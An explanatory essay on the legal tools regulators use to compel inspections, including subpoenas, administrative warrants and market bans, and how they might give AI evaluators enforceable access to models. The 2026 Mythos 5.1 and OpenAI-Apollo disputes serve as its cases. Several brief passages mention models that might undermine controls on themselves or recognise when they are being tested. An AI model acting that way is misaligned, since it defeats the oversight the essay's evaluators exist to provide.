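# Legal powers to enter, compel and punish: how regulatory inspectors get access, and what would give AI evaluators the same right

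## What makes an inspection compulsory

A regulatory inspection is an official examination of a company's premises, records, staff or systems to check whether the company obeys the law. Governments inspect restaurants, mines, banks, drug factories and nuclear plants, and in most of these industries a company cannot simply refuse. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can mostly refuse to have their models examined. Evaluators, the people and organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, work in government institutes, non-profits and private firms, and they usually get access to a model because its developer has agreed to it.

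Developers do not always agree to have their models tested. In early September 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited set of US organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before release, had not received it. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company "declined to submit" the model. If the institute still wanted to test it, what could it lawfully do?

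If a company refuses to share a model, Britain's AI Security Institute can do very little except ask again. It has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

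The choice was not entirely the developers' own. When Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models on 22 September, the White House had reportedly asked both to keep them from the British testers until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). By 12 October the US government had reversed its position, and American developers could again share models early without going against the administration (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that testing would continue, but he also told Bloomberg that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). British law played no part in the institute losing its early access or in regaining it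 about six weeks later.

### The three elements of a compellable right

A compellable right of access is access that a company must give whether or not it agrees. It needs three things:

1. a legal duty on the company to give access;
2. an authority, such as a court or an agency, that can order the company to give it;
3. a legal consequence if the company refuses.

A power to inspect is much weaker if the duty, the authority or the consequence is missing. Without an authority, nobody can settle what the duty requires on a given day, so a company can maintain that it has cooperated enough. If refusal has no consequence, a company can ignore the authority's orders. A government can also put pressure on a company without any legal duty or order, for example by dropping a contract or complaining to the press. Such pressure can work very well. The White House request of September seems to have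 been an example, since the reports describe a request and no legal order. But pressure lasts only as long as the officials applying it want it to.

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, contains all three elements, none of which Britain's institute has. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many products. The Commission may request access to such a model through an API (an interface that lets other software query the model) or by other technical means, including source code, and the provider must supply it. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for failing to comply.

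### Four routes to compulsion

The third element, the consequence, can take very different forms, and a company's lawyers will want to know which one they face.

The classic American route is a court order backed by contempt. The agency asks a judge to order the company to allow the inspection, and if the company disobeys, the court can fine it or jail the person responsible until it grants access. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a workplace-safety inspection, the government had sought this remedy after a business owner turned away an inspector who held a court order. Contempt is hard to ignore because the pressure continues until the company complies, but it is slow because the agency must first go to court, where the company can contest the request. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, within about three weeks of each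 other, so a dispute over access to one model could easily last until after its release, too late for pre-release testing.

When a statute makes refusal an offence or a breach, the regulator does not first need to go to court to make refusal punishable. The regulator or a court imposes a fine, which may grow with each day of delay. Article 92 works this way. The regulator does not enter by force, so a company willing to pay the fine can still refuse access. Whether a fine compels access therefore depends on its size relative to the value of what the company is protecting, which can be very high for a leading AI developer.

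European competition inspectors who meet resistance can also call on national authorities, including the police, to get them inside. Only this route works without any decision by the company. It suits paper files and laptops but is poorly suited to AI models. A large model is a set of very big files that needs many specialised computers to run, along with software and passwords that the developer's engineers control. The police can get an inspector into the server room, but they cannot get the model running so that the inspector can question it.

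The last route is to withhold a licence or access to a market until a company lets inspectors in, without ordering it to do so. This works across borders more easily than the other routes. The US Food and Drug Administration has no power to force its way into a factory abroad, but US law lets it keep out drugs from a factory whose owner refuses an inspection. This route is attractive to a country like Britain because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes, firms based in the United States and China develop most of the most advanced models, beyond the reach of UK jurisdiction.

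But losing access to a market only matters to a company that wants to sell there. Anthropic first released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British sales ban would have cost it little that month. A licence to sell may also come too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of an AI system may arise while its developer uses it internally, often long before release.

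### Consent, and how it runs out

Most inspections use none of these routes, because the company lets the inspector in. In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court expected that the great majority of businesses would consent to inspection without a warrant, and the government had shown it no widespread pattern of refusal.

With the owner's consent, an inspector can lawfully enter premises without any other legal authority, but only as far as that consent goes. An owner who lets an inspector onto the shop floor has not agreed to an inspection of the accounts office, and can generally withdraw consent partway through. These limits matter less when the inspector has a legal power to fall back on, because the owner knows a refusal will lead the inspector to use it. Without such a power, the whole inspection is limited to what the company agrees to.

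OpenAI's current experiment with outside evaluators is an example of voluntary access. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo was to place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They would work under what Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". OpenAI presented the pilot as part of its commitments under a White House accord with AI companies, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) notes that no one was forcing it to do anything. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be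 enough* (2026), the pilot looked much more restrictive than Altman's promise.

In early December the two sides disputed what the agreement covered. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI had described a broader offer of models, training records, monitoring information, staff support and computing resources. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls Apollo's account a mischaracterisation.

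An outsider cannot easily tell who is right, but the legal position is the same either way. An agreement like this one can create real duties, and a court can award damages if a party breaks it. But the company chose the scope, and next time it can choose a narrower one or sign nothing. OpenAI's protocols include one for dispute resolution, which gets its force from the same agreement that set the scope. Apollo has kept a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which could embarrass OpenAI into giving more but cannot oblige it to.

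### What constitutions protect

A state that wants to inspect beyond what has been consented to faces constitutional limits. In the United States the main one is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids the government to carry out unreasonable searches and seizures in business premises as well as homes. The U.S. Supreme Court traced the protection of businesses back to colonial merchants, who resented customs officers with sweeping powers to search for smuggled goods. Apart from a few carefully defined exceptions, a search of private property without proper consent is unreasonable unless a valid warrant authorises it. This rule applies to civil inspections as well as criminal investigations. Without consent, a warrant or an exception, a government inspector may see only what any member of the public may see.

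Businesses get less of this protection than householders do. An agency can get a warrant for a routine inspection by showing that it chose the company by reasonable standards, without showing that the company has probably broken the law. In a few trades with a long history of close supervision, such as selling liquor or firearms, the Court has allowed inspections without a warrant, reasoning that anyone who enters such a business "in effect consents" to the restrictions that come with it.

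Europe relies instead on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and most of the continent and guarantees respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere only on a legal basis, and only where that is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as public safety or the prevention of crime. The European Court of Human Rights took some time to apply Article 8 to business premises. It extended the protection of the "home" to a lawyer's office in *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), and to a company's own premises in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002). In *Niemietz*, the Court added that states might have more room to interfere with business premises than with private ones.

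Article 7 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains nearly the same guarantee, with "communications" in place of "correspondence". It binds the EU's own institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so the European Commission has to respect it when inspecting a company. Under both texts, courts ask whether the inspection is proportionate and whether the company has adequate safeguards against abuse. American courts are more likely to start by asking whether there was a warrant.

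All of these rules restrain governments. A private evaluator invited by the company raises no Fourth Amendment problem, but one sent by the government to act on its behalf may well raise one. Courts developed most of this law for searches of buildings and paper records. How it applies to an order that a company give government testers an account on an unreleased model is much less settled.

### What an AI evaluator needs

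Evaluators want different levels of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert describe three in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), written with Google's support for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. Black-box access means sending a model queries and reading its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model as it works. White-box access covers the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the architecture, the training data and the development documents. The paper is about private evaluators, not regulators, but the levels apply equally well to a government tester.

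Black-box access to a finished model is the easiest kind to give, but Apollo Research argues that it misses a lot. Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and querying the model can't reveal those procedures. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo wants to do deeper evaluations itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about procedures is hard to dispute.

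| What the evaluator may need | What it is for | Nearest familiar inspection tool |
|---|---|---|
| Query access before release | Testing what the model does in response to many prompts | Taking a sample of a product |
| A version without safeguards | Finding out what the model can do when it does not refuse dangerous requests | None |
| Weights and internal workings | Studying or modifying the model directly | Examining machinery on site |
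| Internal records | Checking training logs, test results and incidents | A demand for documents |
| Staff interviews | Learning how the safeguards work in practice | Questioning employees or taking testimony |

Inspectors have long had tools for the last two rows. US workplace-safety law, for example, has authorised inspectors to question employees in private since 1970. The weights are an intermediate case. An inspector learns nothing about them by standing next to the machines that hold them, and copying them is also risky. Hurel and colleagues list model theft, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the evaluation among the security risks of giving outsiders access. A developer may therefore have a reason for refusing to hand over its weights that a judge would take seriously, whereas refusing to answer questions would look much worse.

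The first two rows are the least like entering a building. In a traditional inspection, the owner mostly has to stand aside, whereas query access requires the developer to set up accounts, supply computing power, and keep the model running for days or weeks without secretly swapping it for another. A version without safeguards may not exist until the developer's engineers make one. A warrant to enter gives no right to any of this work, so a law meant to secure it has to impose a separate duty to do it.

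## Demanding records and testimony by administrative subpoena

When an American regulator wants internal records that a company does not want to hand over, it usually issues an administrative subpoena, a written order to produce records or testify. The agency can issue it without a judge's approval, but only a court can make the company obey. Of the things an AI evaluator may need, a subpoena is best suited to getting internal records and staff interviews.

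### The statute and the demand

An agency can demand information only if Congress has given it that power by statute, so a bill that sets up an AI regulator needs a subpoena clause if the regulator is to issue subpoenas. Congress often reuses old wording for such clauses. It gave subpoena power to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception, when it founded the agency in 1914. In 1938 it gave the same power to the official who would enforce the Fair Labor Standards Act, a minimum-wage law.

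A subpoena lists the records the agency wants and sets a time and place for producing them. It can also require a person to testify. In March 1963, for example, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, summoned the president of the William Penn Laundry to testify and bring records relating to the company's 1958 and 1959 tax returns. Some statutes also require the agency to explain its investigation. When the FTC issues a civil investigative demand, its version of a subpoena, it must state the conduct it is investigating and the law that conduct may violate.

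### Why the agency needs no probable cause

Police officers who want a search warrant must show a judge probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe they will find evidence of a crime. An agency that issues a subpoena does not have to, for reasons the U.S. Supreme Court gave in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). The official in charge of the minimum-wage law had demanded payroll and distribution records from two newspaper publishers to find out whether the law covered them and, if so, whether they were breaking it. Both refused on their lawyers' advice, arguing that he first had to prove that the law applied. The publisher of the *Paterson Evening News* had some reason to argue this, because the law covered interstate commerce and the paper sent only about 278 of its 23,000 daily copies outside New Jersey.

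The Court ruled for the official. It held that the Fourth Amendment's rules for searches applied only by analogy, because nobody had entered the publishers' offices or seized their papers, and judges had heard the publishers' objections before deciding whether to order them to produce the listed records. Instead of probable cause, a judge has to find that Congress authorised the investigation, that its purpose is one Congress may pursue, and that the documents are relevant to it. The list must also be specific, and no longer than the inquiry needs. The Court also reasoned that an official who had to prove a violation before seeing the records would often need the records to prove it.

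In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court stated the test in the form lawyers still quote. It is enough that the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The FTC had earlier ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing practices. Four years after accepting their reports of compliance, it asked for new and much more detailed ones, with no evidence that anyone had resumed the practices. The two companies that resisted called this a fishing expedition, and the Court assumed for the sake of argument that it was one. But it reasoned that an agency, like a grand jury, can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or simply to make sure that it is not.

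An AI regulator with subpoena power could demand a developer's test results without suspecting it of anything, as long as the statute authorised the inquiry. It could do so just to check whether the company's safety claims are true.

The laundry case produced a more detailed test, with four parts. The company had argued that the time limit for reopening its taxes had passed unless there was fraud, so the IRS should have to explain why it suspected fraud. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Powell* (1964), the majority disagreed. The IRS had to show only that:

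1. the investigation had a legitimate purpose;
2. the records might be relevant to that purpose;
3. the IRS did not already have the information;
4. the IRS had followed the steps that the tax code required.

Three justices dissented. Courts have since used versions of the *Powell* test for other agencies.

### The company can wait for a judge

An agency generally needs a court to enforce its subpoena. In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Brimson* (1894), the Supreme Court said that an administrative body could not itself fine or jail people for refusing to give it evidence. By 1946 Congress's settled practice was to have agencies seek enforcement in court, and according to *Oklahoma Press*, it had not yet let any of them enforce their own subpoenas.

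A company that objects is expected to first ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. If they cannot agree and the company still refuses, the agency can petition a federal district court. The judge tells the company to explain why it should not comply, both sides file evidence, and the judge enforces the subpoena, narrows it or rejects it. The company risks being held in contempt only if it then disobeys the judge's order. Lawyers use the term "precompliance review" for this chance to put a demand to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment for refusing it.

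A company can usually refuse a subpoena in good faith and pay only its lawyers' fees until a judge rules against it. In *Powell*, a laundry's president appeared in response to a tax summons, declined to produce the books and left. The tax code allowed for arrest, but the Court explained that this provision covered people who ignored a summons or defied it outright, and he had done neither.

There are exceptions. The FTC's statute set a penalty of $100 a day for failing to file special reports, starting thirty days after a notice. The salt producers, who had refused an order to file such reports, complained that the government could delay going to court while the penalties accumulated. In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court was not prepared to say that judges would be powerless against that tactic, but it left the question open. Destroying records during the legal dispute is far riskier than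 refusing to hand them over, because it can be a crime.

Many recipients comply long before any of this happens. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in *Oklahoma Press*, thought that many people had yielded "solely because of the air of authority with which the demand is made", and he wanted only judges to issue subpoenas. Even recipients who object may largely comply. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets, told the FTC that a May 2025 demand was unconstitutional. By its own account, it had already handed over more than 41,000 pages and taken part in at least ten working sessions, and FTC staff kept asking for more, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025).

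A company that does hold out can delay an agency for a long time. The FTC sent its order to the salt producers on 2 September 1947 and gave them thirty days to comply. The Supreme Court ruled for the FTC on 6 February 1950, so the FTC waited at least 29 months for the reports. The IRS waited 20 months for its Supreme Court ruling against the laundry, and then the case still had to go back to the lower court. Most disputes don't reach the Supreme Court and end much sooner. But a leading AI developer can afford to appeal, and in 29 months it would replace its models several times.

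Appeals have become a little less attractive since 2017, because the first judge's decision now carries more weight. The distribution company McLane fired a woman who failed a physical evaluation when she returned from maternity leave. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates discrimination at work, issued a subpoena, and a district judge refused to enforce it in full. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered the question afresh and sided with the agency. The Supreme Court held that an appeals court should overturn such a decision only for an abuse of discretion, according to Willamette Law Online's summary, *McLane Co. v. EEOC* (2017). This can hurt either side, because the standard applies whether the judge enforced the subpoena or refused to.

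An appeals court can still correct a judge who gets the law wrong. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the new standard but would have ruled for the EEOC anyway, because in her view the district judge had wrongly demanded more than relevance (Dinsmore's *Supreme Court Rules Decisions on EEOC Subpoenas Must Be Reviewed*). The majority did not object to broad subpoenas either. Garden's *Opinion analysis* (2017) notes that the majority repeated how much the agency may ask for.

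### Grounds for refusing

Since the threshold is so low, most disputes are about how much the agency demands. The Supreme Court has long refused to let an agency search all of a company's papers in the hope of finding something, and in 1924 it blocked the FTC from doing roughly this to tobacco companies. But large demands can survive if they have clear limits. *Oklahoma Press* cites a case in which the Court enforced a subpoena for all of a company's letters, telegrams and account books over fifteen months. A demand for every safety test on a named AI model would look modest by comparison.

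Companies also object that a subpoena is too burdensome, though they often handle this objection badly. The Supreme Court accepted in 1946 that an examination can cost so much that "it eats up men's substance". But a company has to prove the cost, and it should raise the matter with the agency first. The salt producers told the Court that sending in their books would be expensive. They had never asked the FTC to change the order, and the Court did not accept their lawyers' statements as proof of the expense.

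Legal privilege is a narrower but stronger ground for withholding material. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected a company's confidential communications with its lawyers against an IRS summons, including what ordinary employees had told the lawyers during an internal investigation. The privilege covers the communications but not the facts in them. An AI developer whose lawyers investigated a safety incident could probably withhold what employees told the lawyers, but it could not withhold the training logs just because the lawyers had read them.

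*Hale v. Henkel* (1906) established that corporations have no Fifth Amendment right to withhold evidence that might incriminate them. Nor can an executive withhold the company's records because they would incriminate the executive personally. *Braswell v. United States* (1988) applied this rule even to a man who was the sole shareholder of his companies, though it also barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he had produced the records. But an engineer whom an agency summons to testify can still refuse to give answers that might be self-incriminating.

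The remaining defence is to challenge the agency's motives. Because the agency needs the court's help, *Powell* allows a judge to ask why it wants the records and to refuse if the purpose is improper, "such as to harass the taxpayer" or to force a settlement in another dispute. The recipient must prove the improper purpose. For decades that was very hard, but since 2025 several judges have blocked federal demands because of the motives they saw behind them.

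### Where courts have recently stopped agencies

In November 2023 the media watchdog Media Matters reported that corporate advertisements on the social network X had appeared beside antisemitic posts. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri demanded records from the group. On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a sixteen-page demand for twenty categories of material, including financial statements, communications with other groups, and the data sets and code behind its studies of advertising.

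Normally the group would have had to refuse the demand and wait for the FTC to sue. Instead it went to court first, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism, which the First Amendment protects. In August a district judge found that this was probably true and blocked the demand. The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to suspend that order, but the court refused by two votes to one in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025).

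The majority kept the ordinary rule about waiting but found that it did not fit the case. Media Matters was already suffering because other organisations had stopped working with it and it was holding back from reporting on the FTC. If it had to wait for a lawsuit that might never come, the agency could do this damage without ever facing a judge. As for motive, the FTC's chairman had promised before he got the job to stand up to the "radical left" and investigate advertising boycotts, and he had brought in senior staff who had publicly abused Media Matters. The demand also left out the explanation of the suspected violation that the statute requires. Even so, the judges called the facts "presumably unique" and warned that Media Matters still had "daunting legal hurdles" ahead.

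The FTC withdrew its demand to Media Matters on 16 April 2026, telling the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. It dropped its demand to NewsGuard the same day. The Media Matters case ended on 4 May without a final appeal ruling on the demand. According to Media Matters (2026), the FTC also promised in writing never to send it a substantially similar demand, and backed down only to escape a ruling against the agency.

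The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that welcomed the Media Matters injunction, wrote that courts rarely refuse to enforce an administrative subpoena, and that it is "almost unheard of" for a federal court to block one before the agency has tried to enforce it.

In April 2026, the Supreme Court made it easier to get an early hearing. New Jersey's attorney general issued a subpoena in November 2023 to First Choice, a religious non-profit that runs centres for women with unplanned pregnancies. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Saved the First Amendment From a Preclusion Trap* (2026), an opinion piece supporting First Choice, describes a demand for up to ten years of information, including donors' names, home addresses and employers. First Choice went to federal court, lost in January and November 2024, and lost its appeal that December.

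All nine justices sided with First Choice, which after 29 months won the right to have a federal judge hear its complaint. They held that the demand for donors' details was already harming its freedom of association, which gave it standing to sue even though no state court had yet ordered it to comply (King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026)). The ruling did not settle whether the subpoena was lawful, and the judgment in the U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) sent the case back to the appeals court.

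AI developers probably have little room to resist a subpoena on free-speech grounds. Donor lists and reporters' sources are sensitive because people who fear exposure stop speaking. A demand for the results of a bioweapons test seems less likely to silence anyone, though a developer that had publicly criticized the government might well claim retaliation.

The results have been mixed in a third set of disputes, over the Justice Department's demands for records from providers of gender-related care to minors. In September 2025 a federal district judge quashed its subpoena to Boston Children's Hospital, and another judge later cut back the one to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. QueerDoc, a telehealth practice in Washington State, received a subpoena for fifteen categories of records, including billing data, staff files and patients' medical records. The department's theory was that the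 practice's web pages about puberty blockers and hormones amounted to unlawful drug labelling. A district judge quashed the whole subpoena, finding that the department had issued it to further the administration's declared aim of ending such treatment for minors.

On 14 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed this by two votes to one (Ben Ryan, *US appeals court revives Justice Department subpoena to gender-affirming care provider*, 2026). Judge Carlos Bea wrote that ending the treatment was not in itself an improper policy goal (The Advocate, *Appeals court allows Trump DOJ investigation of transgender telehealth provider to resume*, 2026). In Ryan's summary, the majority wanted specific evidence of bad faith and did not count public statements of policy as such. Judge Richard Paez said in dissent that there was "a mountain of evidence" of the department using the threat of prosecution to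 make providers stop. The subpoena is not yet enforceable in full, because the district judge still has to decide whether particular requests go too far. The department has also turned to a grand jury in Texas to get such records (ABC57, *Trans youth and their parents fight back*).

The Media Matters and QueerDoc rulings suggest that evidence of government hostility towards a particular recipient helps it challenge a subpoena much more than evidence of hostility towards its industry's activities. The comparison is imperfect because the legal claims differed. But the Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and under its approach a developer there could not defeat a subpoena just by showing that the government wanted to slow AI down.

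### What a subpoena reaches

Subpoena statutes cover existing records and testimony about what people already know. The tax code, for example, lists "books, papers, records, or other data" and testimony under oath. For an AI developer, this would include training logs, results of dangerous-capability tests, incident reports and internal messages about whether a model was safe to release. Engineers could have to explain how the safeguards work. Agencies have also asked for code and data sets, as in the demand to Media Matters, although the injunction meant that Media Matters did not have to produce them.

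A model's weights are also data, so on the wording alone a broad subpoena might cover them. A judge would then have to weigh the developer's fear that the weights would be stolen, and even if the agency won, it would still have to get the model running.

Agencies can sometimes make a company produce something new. In *Morton Salt*, the justices upheld an FTC order requiring the salt producers to file reports that did not yet exist. One of the companies warned that the FTC might order car makers to file reports and then make them file the cars as well. The justices declined to draw an exact line, but they said the FTC's power would stop considerably short of that.

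Access to an unreleased model falls between the report and the car. A regulator could argue that answering its queries is another way of supplying information, and the developer could reply that setting up and running a model for outsiders is not filing a report. None of these cases involved an order to let outsiders run new tests, so a regulator that relied on an ordinary subpoena clause would be taking a risk that might take 29 months to resolve. If the developer never tested whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent, it has no record of the answer to hand over.

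## Entering business premises with a warrant: Marshall v. Barlow's

An agency can get papers by subpoena, but an inspector who wants to watch machines running has to go to the company. If the owner objects, American law usually requires the inspector to get a judge's permission first, in the form of an administrative warrant. The Supreme Court established this requirement in two 1967 cases about city inspectors and extended it in 1978, in Marshall v. Barlow's, to the federal agency that inspects workplaces.

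### Two men who turned inspectors away

On 6 November 1963 a housing inspector visited an apartment building in San Francisco for its annual check. The manager told him that the ground-floor tenant, Camara, was living in the back of his unit, which the inspector believed the building's permit did not allow. Camara refused to let him in without a search warrant. He refused again two days later, and again on 22 November, when two inspectors told him that the law required him to admit them. The city then prosecuted him for refusing a lawful inspection, an offence punishable by up to six months in jail.

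The city had reason to expect to win, because in 1959 the Supreme Court had upheld, by five votes to four, the conviction of a Baltimore householder who refused to let in a health inspector. The majority reasoned that an inspector who only checks whether a building meets minimum standards hardly touches the privacy that the Constitution protects.

In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned that view. It thought it strange that the Fourth Amendment should fully protect people only when the police suspected them of a crime. It also noted that the person at the door cannot know whether the city really needs to inspect this home, how far the inspector may look, or whether the visitor is a genuine inspector. Camara could challenge any of this only by refusing entry and risking a conviction. If inspectors needed a warrant, a judge could settle these questions before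 anyone went in.

The Court then had to decide what an inspector must show a judge to get a warrant. Camara argued that the city needed evidence that his own flat broke the housing code. Cities inspect whole districts because many dangers, such as faulty wiring, cannot be seen from the street and are sometimes unknown to residents, so his standard would have ended routine inspection. The Court weighed the need for these inspections against the intrusion, which it considered fairly limited because the inspector is not looking for evidence of crime. It concluded that a judge may issue a warrant if the city has reasonable standards for inspecting an area and the dwelling meets them. The standards can depend on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood.

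On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court's *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) extended the warrant rule to the parts of business premises that are closed to the public. See had refused to open his locked warehouse to a Seattle fire inspector and received a suspended fine of $100. The Court relied heavily on its subpoena cases, because the justices saw no sense in giving a company less protection against an official who walks in than against a written demand.

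Both men escaped punishment because they had a constitutional right to insist on a warrant. So a government ordinarily cannot fine or jail someone simply for turning away an inspector without a warrant, but it can punish disobedience once a judge has issued one.

Justice Tom Clark dissented in both cases, joined by two colleagues. He thought the new warrants would be worthless because they would be identical except for the street number, and he predicted that officials would have them "printed up in pads of a thousand or more". He also expected far more people to refuse entry once they learned they could.

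### The visit to Barlow's

Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act three years later. The Act created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, and gave its inspectors the right to enter workplaces "without delay". The Act did not mention warrants. It covered an estimated 4.1 million businesses.

Barlow's, Inc. was an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. On the morning of 11 September 1975, an OSHA inspector entered its customer area, showed his credentials and told the president, Ferrol "Bill" Barlow, that he wanted to inspect the working areas. Barlow asked whether anyone had complained about the company. The inspector said no one had, and that the firm had simply turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked whether the inspector had a search warrant. He did not, and Barlow refused to let him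 past the customer area.

Three months later the Secretary of Labor asked a federal court to order Barlow to admit the inspector. The court issued the order on 30 December, and Barlow refused again when officials presented it on 5 January 1976. He then sued to stop the inspections, and at the end of that year three federal judges ruled in his favour and barred OSHA from inspecting without warrants. While the government appealed, Justice William Rehnquist limited the ruling to Barlow's own premises (Schroeder, *The Search Warrant Requirement for OSHA Inspections*, 1978), so OSHA kept inspecting other businesses.

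The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Barlow by five votes to three on 23 May 1978, more than two and a half years after the visit. Justice Byron White, who had also written the two 1967 opinions, wrote for the majority. Justice William Brennan took no part.

### The government's arguments and the majority's answers

The government first argued that Barlow had in effect consented to inspection. It reasoned that because federal law had long set wages and hours for government contractors, any firm engaged in interstate commerce was used to close supervision. The majority replied that few businesses can avoid affecting interstate commerce, and that doing so was consent only in a fictional sense. It also held that Barlow had not opened his workshop to officials by letting his employees into it. Employees were free to report what they saw there, but that did not entitle an inspector to search it without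 a warrant.

The argument about surprise was harder to answer, because an employer could correct or disguise many hazards while the inspector went to get a warrant. The majority answered that OSHA could ask a judge for a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without telling the company, and then return unannounced. It also doubted that delay was so damaging, since OSHA's own regulation already told inspectors who were refused entry to report back so that the agency could go to court. In this case, the government had even chosen a procedure that gave Barlow notice.

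The government also feared that requiring warrants would burden its inspectors and the courts. The majority doubted that the burden would be unmanageable, mainly because it expected most businesses to consent. It conceded in a footnote that the ruling might encourage owners to refuse, and that the Court would have to wait for evidence of this effect.

Finally, the government said that a warrant would add little, because the Act already required inspectors to show their credentials and come at reasonable times. The majority replied that without warrants, officers in the field had "almost unbridled discretion" over whom to search and when. With a warrant, a neutral official would have confirmed that the statute authorised the visit and that the agency had chosen the company under a proper plan. The owner would also learn what the inspector could examine. The majority thought this especially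 important for documents, and rejected the government's claim that inspectors could, without a warrant, go through any records directly related to an inspection.

Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, objected to the new kind of warrant as much as to the requirement to get one. He read the Fourth Amendment as two separate rules, one forbidding unreasonable searches and the other forbidding warrants without probable cause. The framers had seen officials abuse general warrants, so they limited warrants strictly, and in his view a court should judge a routine inspection only by whether it was reasonable. The majority instead required a warrant but relaxed the conditions for issuing it. He saw no benefit to the employer, since the judge would only check whether the visit followed a schedule that senior officials had already drawn up.

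Stevens also disputed the majority's prediction about consent. He reasoned that some employers have violations to hide, so a right to refuse would lead to more refusals. OSHA would then have to make wasted trips or get warrants in advance for every inspection, and the second option would undermine the majority's assurance that the burden would be small. He would have deferred to Congress's judgment on this question.

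The ruling also put other laws in doubt. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (1978) listed seven mining and environmental statutes that let inspectors enter without warrants. Some carried penalties of up to $25,000 for refusing entry, and the article said these penalties were probably unconstitutional where the inspector had no warrant. The majority had said only that whether a statute could allow warrantless entry would depend on its enforcement needs and privacy protections.

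### Two ways to get a warrant

An agency can justify an administrative warrant with specific evidence of a violation. OSHA usually gets this evidence from an employee, who must submit a signed, written complaint that describes the problem in reasonable detail. The judge decides only whether the complaint gives enough reason to inspect, not whether it is true. Courts have also accepted an employer's past record as evidence. One court let OSHA use a company's earlier citation over silica, a dust that damages the lungs, to get a warrant for the company's new plant.

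Courts soon disagreed about how much of a workplace an inspector may see based on one complaint. Some confined the inspector to the area in the complaint, while others allowed a "wall to wall" inspection (Maczynski 1981, *Permissible Scope of OSHA Inspection Warrants*). Maczynski thought both approaches were flawed and wanted the scope to depend on the alleged violations and the surrounding circumstances. According to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, OSHA now normally asks for a narrow warrant in these cases and seeks a broader one only if specific evidence, such as injury records, supports it.

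The alternative is a neutral inspection plan, which requires no suspicion at all. The plan may take account of accident rates in an industry, the number of people employed there, or how long ago the last inspection took place. Suppose that an OSHA office wants to reduce injuries in foundries. It might proceed like this:

1. It lists every foundry in its area, 90 in all.
2. It removes the 30 that it inspected in the past two years.
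3. It has enough staff for 20 visits this year, so it draws 20 of the remaining 60 at random.
4. Its inspectors visit those 20 in the order of the draw.

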